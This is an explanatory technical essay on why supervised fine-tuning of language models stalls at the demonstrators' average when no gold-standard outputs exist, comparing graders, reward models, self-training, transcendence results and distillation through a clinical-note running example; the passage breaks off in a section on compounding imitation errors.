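# Why supervised fine-tuning stalls when a task has no gold-standard outputs

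## Supervised fine-tuning, graders and tasks without ideal answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a large body of documents (pretraining), then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or do a particular job. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of this further training. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. OpenAI's *Model optimization* defines SFT in much the same way, with the developer providing examples of correct responses, often human-written "ground truth".

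Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on having ideal answers to train on. For many tasks nobody has them, although a person or a program can tell a good answer from a bad one once the model has produced it. The model then has nothing suitable to imitate and stops improving.

### How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The network uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats writing an answer as a series of decisions, in which each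 chosen token becomes part of the text used to make the next decision.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable parameters. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

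If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer's probability is the product of these, 0.18. Long answers have tiny probabilities. A 300-token note has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion even when the model gives each token a probability of 0.9.

A model assigns probabilities to all possible answers to a prompt, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*.

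### The loss and what one step of training changes

An example answer that the model learns to imitate is a *demonstration*. A *gold-standard output* is a demonstration good enough to count as the ideal answer to its prompt. For one demonstration, SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is minus the logarithm of the product above. The loss falls as the demonstration becomes more probable, and would reach zero if the model were certain of every token. For the three-token answer it is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.11, or about 1.7.

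Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining. The main change, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that developers mask the prompt and count only the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask. The case for masking is especially clear in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), where the inputs are random bits and training a model to guess them is useless. Developers also take smaller steps than in pretraining. Lambert reports that for OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate (the number that sets the size of each adjustment) drops from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT.

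Suppose a demonstration contains a clinical note in which "Patient reports" is followed by "pain". At that position, the model gives "swelling" a probability of 0.5, "nausea" 0.3 and "pain" 0.2. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's raw score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one in the demonstration. A training step moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "pain" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the scores of "swelling" in proportion to 0.5 and "nausea" in proportion to 0.3. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, far larger than anything in real training, the new probabilities are 0.46 for "pain", 0.31 for "swelling" and 0.23 for "nausea". As the probability of "pain" approaches 1, the updates get smaller.

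In practice the step changes the shared parameters $\theta$, so it also alters the model's predictions on prompts that the training data never contained. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out an approximation for this, after Ren and Sutherland. When the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on the example $(x, y)$, the change in its log-probabilities on some other prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y).$$

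Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the slope just described, the difference between the model's prediction and the demonstration. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a parameter change that moves the scores on $x$ also moves those on $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts a change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer but is more complicated for later tokens, because each depends on the text before it. It still explains why fine-tuning on some clinical notes affects the rest. Where $\mathcal{K}$ is large, the model carries over what it learned from one note to another, including any errors.

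The calculation contains no term for quality. If a demonstration contains the wrong dose, the training step makes that dose more probable, just as strongly as it would the right one. For this reason, Chaudhari and colleagues class SFT as behaviourist. A developer who wants good summaries gives the model good summaries to imitate, and never has to state what makes a summary good. This is convenient, but it makes whoever supplies the demonstrations wholly responsible for quality.

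### Graders

A *grader* is anything that scores a model's finished answer. Formally, it is a function $r(x, y)$ that maps a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to a number. A *verifier* is a grader that only marks answers as correct or incorrect. What someone must supply before a grader can run varies considerably.

Programming tasks can be graded with unit tests, which are small programs that call the model's code with chosen inputs and check the results. A function for sorting dates passes if it returns every test list in order, and the tests can be written by someone who hasn't written the function. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* reports three main applications from early users, one of which is code that must pass deterministic tests.

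An exact-match grader compares the model's answer with a stored reference text. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends this sort of check for questions with a straightforward right answer, such as the name of a city. The reference is often very short. For a long arithmetic problem, it may be only a four-digit result, so a developer can have the correct answer to every problem and still have no worked solutions for a model to imitate.

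Other qualities are hard to check with either tests or answer keys. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants humorous replies but can't write down objective criteria for humour. People can still read two jokes and pick the funnier one, so human comparison works as a grader here, although *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent.

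A learned *reward model* makes a limited stock of human comparisons go further. Summarisation was one of its early applications. Annotators compare pairs of summaries, and developers train a second neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, to give each summary a single score. In the standard version, which Lambert derives in full, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

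$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma$ of the difference between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these differences, so a score of 3.2 means little by itself. Annotators can produce preference pairs quickly by ranking several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Developers can also train reward models on labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect, or on labels for each step of a chain of reasoning.

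The remaining kind of grader is a language model with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. It suits clinical notes well, where the criteria might be that the note records the patient's allergies, that it invents no findings, and that the treatment plan matches the diagnosis. In the judging prompt of *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the grading model receives the question, the response and a numbered list of criteria, and returns a true-or-false verdict on each with a one-sentence reason. The researchers then combine the verdicts into one reward. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) treats the expense of good rubrics for individual prompts as a practical obstacle, and addresses it by training a model to write them. The teacher in that training receives a reference answer to each question, so a task without reference answers would need another source of rubrics.

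Developers can also combine graders in a program, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* illustrates. The guide covers a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In its example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string check scores the verdict 0 or 1. A second language model scores the explanation between 0 and 1, using written standards for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each part counts for half, so a correct verdict with an explanation worth 0.75 scores 0.875.

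The example is not a pure case of a task without ideal answers, because every row of its training data contains a reference verdict and a reference explanation, which the graders compare with the model's answers. A developer could have run SFT on the same dataset. A rubric that refers only to the policy document would remove the need for the reference explanations. OpenAI states in the same guide that it is winding down the fine-tuning platform. Under its published timeline, even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

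### The problem

Suppose that a developer has a set of prompts, a grader $r$ and a base model, meaning the model as it stands before fine-tuning on the task. The quantity to raise is the average score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

which is what the grader would give on average if the model answered every prompt many times. $J$ is too low. Either the model performs badly from the start, or it has improved for a while and then levelled off below what the job requires. And for none of the prompts does the developer have an ideal answer.

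The SFT loss needs a target output $y$ for every input $x$. A grader cannot supply one because it takes an output and returns a number. Charles O'Neill describes this problem in Baseten's *Iterative SFT (iSFT)* (2025), a post about models that write dental and emergency-department notes.

Ideal answers may be missing simply because they are too expensive to write. Lambert mentions No Robots, a dataset of around 10,000 human-written samples that was state of the art soon after the release of ChatGPT. If a careful clinical note takes twenty minutes to write, a clinician would need more than 3,300 hours to write that many. A larger budget may not help where few people have the skill. OpenAI's suggested uses for reinforcement fine-tuning include medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law, and the people qualified to do either already have full-time work.

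Some tasks have many acceptable answers and no single ideal one. Two good doctors, for example, will write different notes on the same consultation. OpenAI advises developers to check that experts working independently converge on the same answers before they attempt reinforcement fine-tuning. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most writing. For grading, it seems enough that experts agree on which answers should fail. The doctors' notes can differ in every sentence, as long as both doctors would fail a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy.

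For other tasks, no person can write the answer at any price. A company may want a routine that runs faster than any its engineers have written. The engineers can test whether a candidate gives correct results and time how fast it runs, but nobody can put the ideal program in a training set because it does not exist yet.

Having few gold answers is different from having none, because SFT can do a lot with a small number. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 well-crafted demonstrations. Lambert also finds that small, focused datasets can give strong results in narrow domains such as chat, though he makes an exception for harder skills such as mathematics and code. A developer with 50 excellent notes should probably fine-tune on them before trying anything more complicated. The shortage becomes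 the problem described here only if the model still falls short after learning what it can from those notes and nobody can provide more.

### A running example

We can compare the remedies with a small numerical example. A model writes clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and a grader gives each note 0, 0.5 or 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model can choose from only three notes, one for each score. The base model produces them as follows.

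| Score of the note | Probability under the base model | Contribution to the mean score | SFT loss if this note were the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The mean score is 0.175. In practice there would be far more possible notes, and each score would cover an enormous number of wordings, each with a tiny probability.

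The last column is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. It is related to the first column only through how likely the base model is to write each note. The loss is highest for the best note only because the base model rarely writes it. SFT would make any note it was given as a demonstration more probable, so the mean score would rise if that note scored 1 and fall if it scored 0. The developer in the example has no demonstrations, only the transcripts, the model and the grader.

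## What imitation training converges to

Suppose the developer in the running example pays clinicians to write notes for the transcripts. The clinicians are competent but busy, and their notes vary in quality. The grader would give 20% of the notes a score of 0, 50% a score of 0.5 and 30% a score of 1, for an average of 0.55. SFT on these notes would help a great deal at first, because the base model averages only 0.175, but the model's average score would stop rising at about 0.55.

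### The demonstrators' average as a ceiling

Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the demonstrators give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited demonstrations, the average SFT loss on that prompt is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of } q} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}.$$

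The entropy measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators'. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimising the SFT loss therefore means minimising this divergence, and the ideal result is a model that gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. Because this includes their weak answers, the model's mean score equals theirs.

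The table compares three models. The last column is each model's average SFT loss on the clinicians' notes.

| Model | Notes scoring 0 | Notes scoring 0.5 | Notes scoring 1 | Mean score | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.175 | 1.66 |
| Perfect copy of the clinicians | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.55 | 1.03 |
| A much better model | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.925 | 2.13 |

The best model has the highest loss, because it gives a probability of only 0.05 to the mediocre notes that make up half of the training data. Fine-tuning it on the clinicians' notes would lower its mean score from 0.925 towards 0.55.

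Buying more notes from the same clinicians doesn't help, because the notes would still score 0.55 on average. The average score of 50 notes has a standard error of 0.05, so a small batch might be slightly better or worse than 0.55 by luck. With 5,000 notes, the standard error is 0.005, so the average is likely to be much closer to 0.55.

A model trained on several people's answers has a similar limit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that the ideal imitator's probabilities are the average of its demonstrators' probabilities. Its mean score is then the average of their mean scores, so at least one demonstrator scores at least as high as the model. If three clinicians have mean scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, the model's mean score is 0.55. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any distribution, and demonstrators who are equally likely to answer any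 given prompt.

### Training on the model's own answers

A developer who can't afford clinicians might let the model write its own demonstrations. If the developer keeps all of them, $q$ is the model's own distribution, the KL divergence is already zero, and there is nothing left to minimise. The same result follows from the slope of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

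When a model trains on its own outputs, the changes to its raw scores cancel out on average because probabilities add up to 1. For example, the base model writes the note that scores 1 only 5% of the time. If each whole note is treated as one choice with its own raw score (logit), training on the best note raises that note's logit in proportion to 0.95. The other 95% of the time, the model trains on some other note, which raises that note's logit and lowers the best note's in proportion to 0.05. The average change to the best note's logit is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05, which is zero. The changes stop cancelling if a grader discards the bad notes, because the remaining notes no longer follow the model's own distribution.

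The change is zero only on average. Each batch is a finite sample, and training on it pulls the model towards whatever the batch happens to contain. Suppose the developer draws 20 notes from the base model and trains until the model reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 scores 1, in which case the best note's probability drops to zero and no later round can bring it back. If the developer keeps repeating the procedure, chance eliminates notes until only one is left. That note has a 70% chance of scoring 0, a 25% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 5% chance of scoring 1. The mean score across all possible runs is still 0.175, but each run ends with a model that always writes the same note.

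*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves a general version of this. The average over possible runs stays where it started, while individual runs spread out around it. If every round copies a fixed number of samples, each run settles after finitely many rounds. Diversity starts shrinking well before then. With 20 notes per round, the chance that two notes from the model differ falls from 45% to an expected 16% after 20 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives bounds on this kind of loss. For a simple model of word sequences trained on Wikipedia text, earlier theory guaranteed total collapse only after about a million rounds, while the new bounds give an upper limit on the number of distinct tokens that survive each round.

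Larger samples slow the drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the accumulated error as a random walk and studies schedules in which the sample for round $t$ grows like $t^{1+s}$. Each round adds variance roughly inversely proportional to its sample size. The total grows without limit if the sample size is constant, but stays finite under these schedules for any $s$ above zero. Ordinary fine-tuning also takes small steps and doesn't reproduce each batch exactly, so one round usually does much less damage than in the 20-note example. But a growing sample only preserves what the model started with, since it contains no information about which notes are good.

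One recent result seems to contradict this. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models tested improved, by between 2.1 and 12.9 percentage points.

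The zero result doesn't apply here because the researchers changed the distribution before sampling from it. They adjusted the *temperature*, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads them out. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token. They also truncated the distribution so the model couldn't choose unlikely tokens.

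Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but many wrong tokens each have a little probability. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches would work and the model benefits from trying different ones. No single temperature suits both. Training on truncated samples lowers the probability of the wrong tokens while leaving the useful alternatives available. To check whether they could get the same effect without training, the researchers adjusted the original model's temperature, but its score moved only between 41.3% and 43.5%. In a search over settings, the best run with truncation also beat every run without it.

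Nothing in this procedure identifies correct programs, so the improvement must come from ability the model already had but used poorly. Reshaping the distribution without a grader can also make a model worse. If the developer of the clinical-note model sampled whole notes at a temperature of 0.5 and trained on them, the most common note, which scores 0, would become more common, and the mean score would fall from 0.175 to about 0.06.

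### Serious errors and differences in wording

Because the SFT loss has no term for quality, it also gives dangerous errors and harmless ones the same weight. Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin", and after "is" the model gives "allergic" a probability of 0.8 and "not" 0.2. Writing "not" here could kill someone. Elsewhere the demonstration has "reports a headache", and the model gives "reports" a probability of 0.8 and "describes" 0.2, though writing "describes" would be harmless. The loss is 0.22 in both places, and the training step pushes equally hard on the raw scores (logits).

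Choices of wording also far outnumber dangerous facts. If a note has 60 places where clinicians are equally likely to use either of two phrasings, those places contribute about 42 to the loss, which training cannot reduce. Getting the allergy right every time would lower the loss by 0.22, about half of one per cent, which a developer watching only the loss would barely notice.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one reason why imitation falls short of what people want. The paper adds that the objective makes a model put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones, and that a model can go wrong when it continues its own text. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a human's answer. When it writes by itself, a slip leaves it continuing text unlike anything in the training data. If the chance of a slip is 1 in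 1,000 per token, about 26% of 300-token notes contain at least one. A real model may therefore perform below its demonstrators' average even when it has learned their behaviour closely.

They also found that probability stopped predicting quality once the summaries were good. They took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked whether people preferred the one to which a supervised model gave the higher probability. For pairs written by a small supervised model, people preferred the more probable summary 59% to 62% of the time, depending on which supervised model supplied the probabilities. Guessing would give 50%. For pairs written by the researchers' best model, the rate fell to 47% or 48%, while a reward model trained on human comparisons still predicted people's preference for 62% of those pairs.

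### The summarisation experiment of 2020

The main experiment in the same work compared imitation with training on people's judgments. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR". Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, set aside about 5% for validation, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models of several sizes on the rest. They then hired people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on the resulting 64,832 comparisons. Finally, they trained the supervised models further to raise the reward model's score, using a policy-gradient method with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model.

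People then compared each model's summaries with the Reddit users' summaries. A perfect imitator would win half of these comparisons. A supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won 43%, while a model with 1.3 billion parameters that was also trained on human comparisons won 61%. People also rated overall quality on a seven-point scale. They gave the top mark to 23% of the Reddit users' summaries and 20% of those by a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, as one would expect from a slightly imperfect copy. The model of the same size trained on comparisons got the top mark for 45% of its summaries.

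Some of this difference came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. The researchers estimated which summaries people would prefer if the lengths were equal, using a statistical model that predicts preference from the systems that wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the comparison-trained models by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still beat the Reddit users' summaries about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained roughly a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

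The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are better than excellent demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues paid for thousands of hours of work on the comparisons but didn't put equal time into writing good summaries, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Cunningham (2023) also points out, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, that the people judging the summaries had explicit criteria that the original writers apparently weren't trying to meet. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on the right goal. That is still useful to a developer, since people often wrote the available demonstrations for some other purpose.

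News summaries are an even clearer case of poor reference answers. A widely used dataset pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights from the news sites. People in the study rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 comparisons in which people strongly preferred the opening sentences. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. A model that copied the highlights perfectly would score no higher than a program that returns the first three sentences.

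In the same study, Google's T5 model outscored the highlights it was trained on. Its summaries averaged 5.92, against 5.54 for the highlights, and were almost exactly the same length.

### How imitators beat their demonstrators

The KL result describes a model that samples from its learned probabilities on prompts like those in its training data. Stiennon and colleagues instead used T5 summaries produced by beam search, which looks for an answer with high overall probability. The model can hardly predict the facts that highlight writers add from outside the article, so a search for probable summaries will tend to leave them out. This probably accounts for some of T5's advantage, though T5 also copied heavily from the articles.

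Discarding unusual answers works best when different demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose three experts answer a set of yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. A model trained on all their answers learns to say yes with probability two-thirds where two experts said yes and one said no. At temperature 1, it is right 70% of the time, as the KL result predicts. At temperature 0, it always gives the majority's answer, so it is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such experts, it would be right 92% of the time.

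Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call it *transcendence* when an imitator outperforms all its demonstrators. They prove that if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best demonstrator, then sampling at a low enough temperature does too. This can happen even with a single demonstrator, if that person's errors are random. When an expert usually picks the best answer but sometimes picks at random, the best answer is still the most probable, and a low temperature removes the other answers.

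They tested the argument on chess, with training data drawn from about a billion human games on the website Lichess. They trained separate small models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data included only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

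The gain came mostly from a limited number of positions. When the researchers lowered the temperature of the weakest model, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. These are plausibly positions where weak players make different blunders, but most avoid any particular one. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and their measurements of common positions support this. Averaging may correct the random mistakes that separate a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500, but it can't supply the knowledge that a player rated 2000 has and one rated 1500 lacks.

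Majority voting doesn't help if the three experts always make the same mistakes, because their majority is then right 70% of the time, just like each of them. Partial overlap limits the gain. Suppose all the experts have the same misconception about 20% of the questions and answer the rest correctly 87.5% of the time, so that each is still right 70% of the time. The majority then can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many experts vote. For example, clinicians who trained at the same hospital may all leave out allergies that the patient doesn't mention unprompted, in which case the most probable note will leave them out too.

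The right answer must also be the most common one, which is harder to guarantee for long texts than for chess moves. In the running example, the most common note after SFT on the clinicians' notes scores 0.5. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the model write that note every time, lowering the mean score from 0.55 to 0.5. In the Reddit experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for all their models because it worked best, but the human-written reference summaries were still preferred to the supervised model's in 57% of comparisons.

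An imitator can also beat each demonstrator when people mostly write about what they know. If a cardiologist and a dentist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, each scores 70% on an even mix of questions. If each field's specialist supplies 80% of the answers in that field, the combined data are right 82% of the time, and so is a model that copies them faithfully. This is consistent with the KL result, because 82% is the average quality of the demonstrations. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*, as opposed to the *skill denoising* of a majority vote. They prove that, with two experts, skill selection requires each to write more, on balance, where that expert is better than the other. Imitation does worse than the average person where the worst-informed people write the most, which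 Cunningham suggests happens with conspiracy theories.

To test both routes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have learned them beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some correct knowledge and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the paragraphs. In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. It could do so because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, while their right answers agreed. On yes-or-no questions, where there is only one wrong answer, the majority of three experts who were each right 40% of the time would be right only 35% of the time. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and accuracy came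 close to 100% when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects.

Abreu and colleagues' remaining route, *skill generalisation*, concerns questions that none of the demonstrators could answer. If one expert knows where a person works and another knows which city the employer is in, the model has to combine the two facts to say which city the person works in. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of combining facts known to a single expert. It then answered 34% of questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, but the model then only had to recall one expert's fact and then the other's. Since it knew the individual facts almost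 perfectly, combining them was clearly the hard part.

Combining their methods may help the company that wants a routine faster than any its engineers have written. A model trained on their code could combine one engineer's way of storing data with another's way of looping over it, and the result might run faster than either original. But if the faster routine needs a trick that none of the engineers has used, imitation training does not make the model more likely to produce it. Abreu and colleagues exclude such cases, which they call skill discovery, from their framework. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise describe their chess result as the removal of errors, and say it offers no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

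## Using answers from other models or from weaker supervisors

A developer without good notes to imitate might ask a larger language model to write some. Training one model (the *student*) on the output of another (the *teacher*) is called *distillation*. In the simplest version, the teacher writes one note per transcript and the student goes through ordinary SFT on those notes.

The student's mean score then moves towards the teacher's, for the same reason it moved towards the clinicians'. If the teacher's notes average 0.8, the student's score rises from 0.175 and levels off near 0.8. If they average 0.1, because the teacher is good at most things but bad at dental notes, training makes the student worse. The developer can easily check this in advance by running the grader on 200 of the teacher's notes, which gives the teacher's average to within about 0.07. For some tasks, no suitable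 teacher exists. The company that wants a routine faster than any its engineers have written can't distil one from a model that writes slower routines.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, several groups reported that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT after training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters and between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

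Much of this was style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT had a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the answers before training and 98% after. In one example, the best imitator gave a completely wrong explanation of how one learning algorithm improves on another, but structured it as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary.

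The researchers also measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about topics covered by Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered accuracy, while training on a small set of similar questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two-thirds for the larger one. Format may explain some of this difference. The benchmark marks an answer correct only if it matches the stored one, which penalises a chatty style, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They based the prompts for the 6,000 questions on ten examples from the benchmark's validation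 set, so training on those questions also taught the expected form of answer. Still, broad imitation did not improve results on their tests of general knowledge and coding either, whereas larger base models did better on all of them.

For the developer of the clinical-note model, the narrow result matters more than the broad one, because thousands of teacher-written notes might well make a small model better at writing notes. The crowd workers' ratings are a reason to choose graders carefully, since a grader swayed by fluent, confident prose will overestimate what the student has learned.

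### Distilling written-out reasoning

Distillation has since worked much better in mathematics and code, where a teacher can write out its reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, including about 600,000 reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, the student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% on the first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with RL instead.

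These students started from much better base models than the 2023 LLaMA, and their data covered the skill that the test measured. A worked solution also gives a student thousands of tokens to learn from, while a factual answer gives a handful. But DeepSeek sampled several traces per problem and kept those with correct answers, so grading explains part of the success. The developer of the clinical-note model could likewise discard every teacher-written note that scores below 1.

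### A teacher's answers compared with a grader's scores

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with RL on a task that has no single ideal answer. Each prompt contains several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". The experiments started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already received extra training in mathematics and code.

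For distillation, they fine-tuned it on answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. For RL, they didn't need the teacher's answers. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B checked each answer from the model being trained against the list. The reward was the share of items that GPT-OSS-20B marked "yes". They tested the results on IFEval, where programs check whether an answer follows its instructions, and on two mathematics benchmarks.

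| Model | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 |
| SFT on the 120B model's answers | 81.93 | 83.60 | 31.83 |
| RL with the 20B verifier | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 |

Distillation achieved almost four-fifths of RL's gain on IFEval. The remaining difference of 2.3 points is small for a benchmark with 541 prompts. If each score is the share of prompts passed in one run, the standard error of the difference is also about 2.3 points. The 6-point difference on MATH500 is harder to attribute to chance. Dash and colleagues say it arises because SFT forces the model to match another model's text and can overwrite earlier skills, while RL leaves unchanged whatever the reward doesn't penalise. Neither kind of training included mathematics problems, so a developer who tests only the target task would miss this side effect.

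The comparison is less one-sided than the model sizes (120B and 20B) suggest, because the RL run also relied on a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, to write its checklists. Weaker checklists gave smaller gains. Dash and colleagues do not mention removing the 120B model's failed answers before SFT, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one base model, in one domain. Still, the result supports the claim that a strong model's criteria can be at least as useful as its answers.

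### Errors that lead to more errors

A student model that makes a mistake has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, just as it would if it had been trained on human demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn to play racing and platform games by copying an expert. An expert driver rarely drifts off the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto it.

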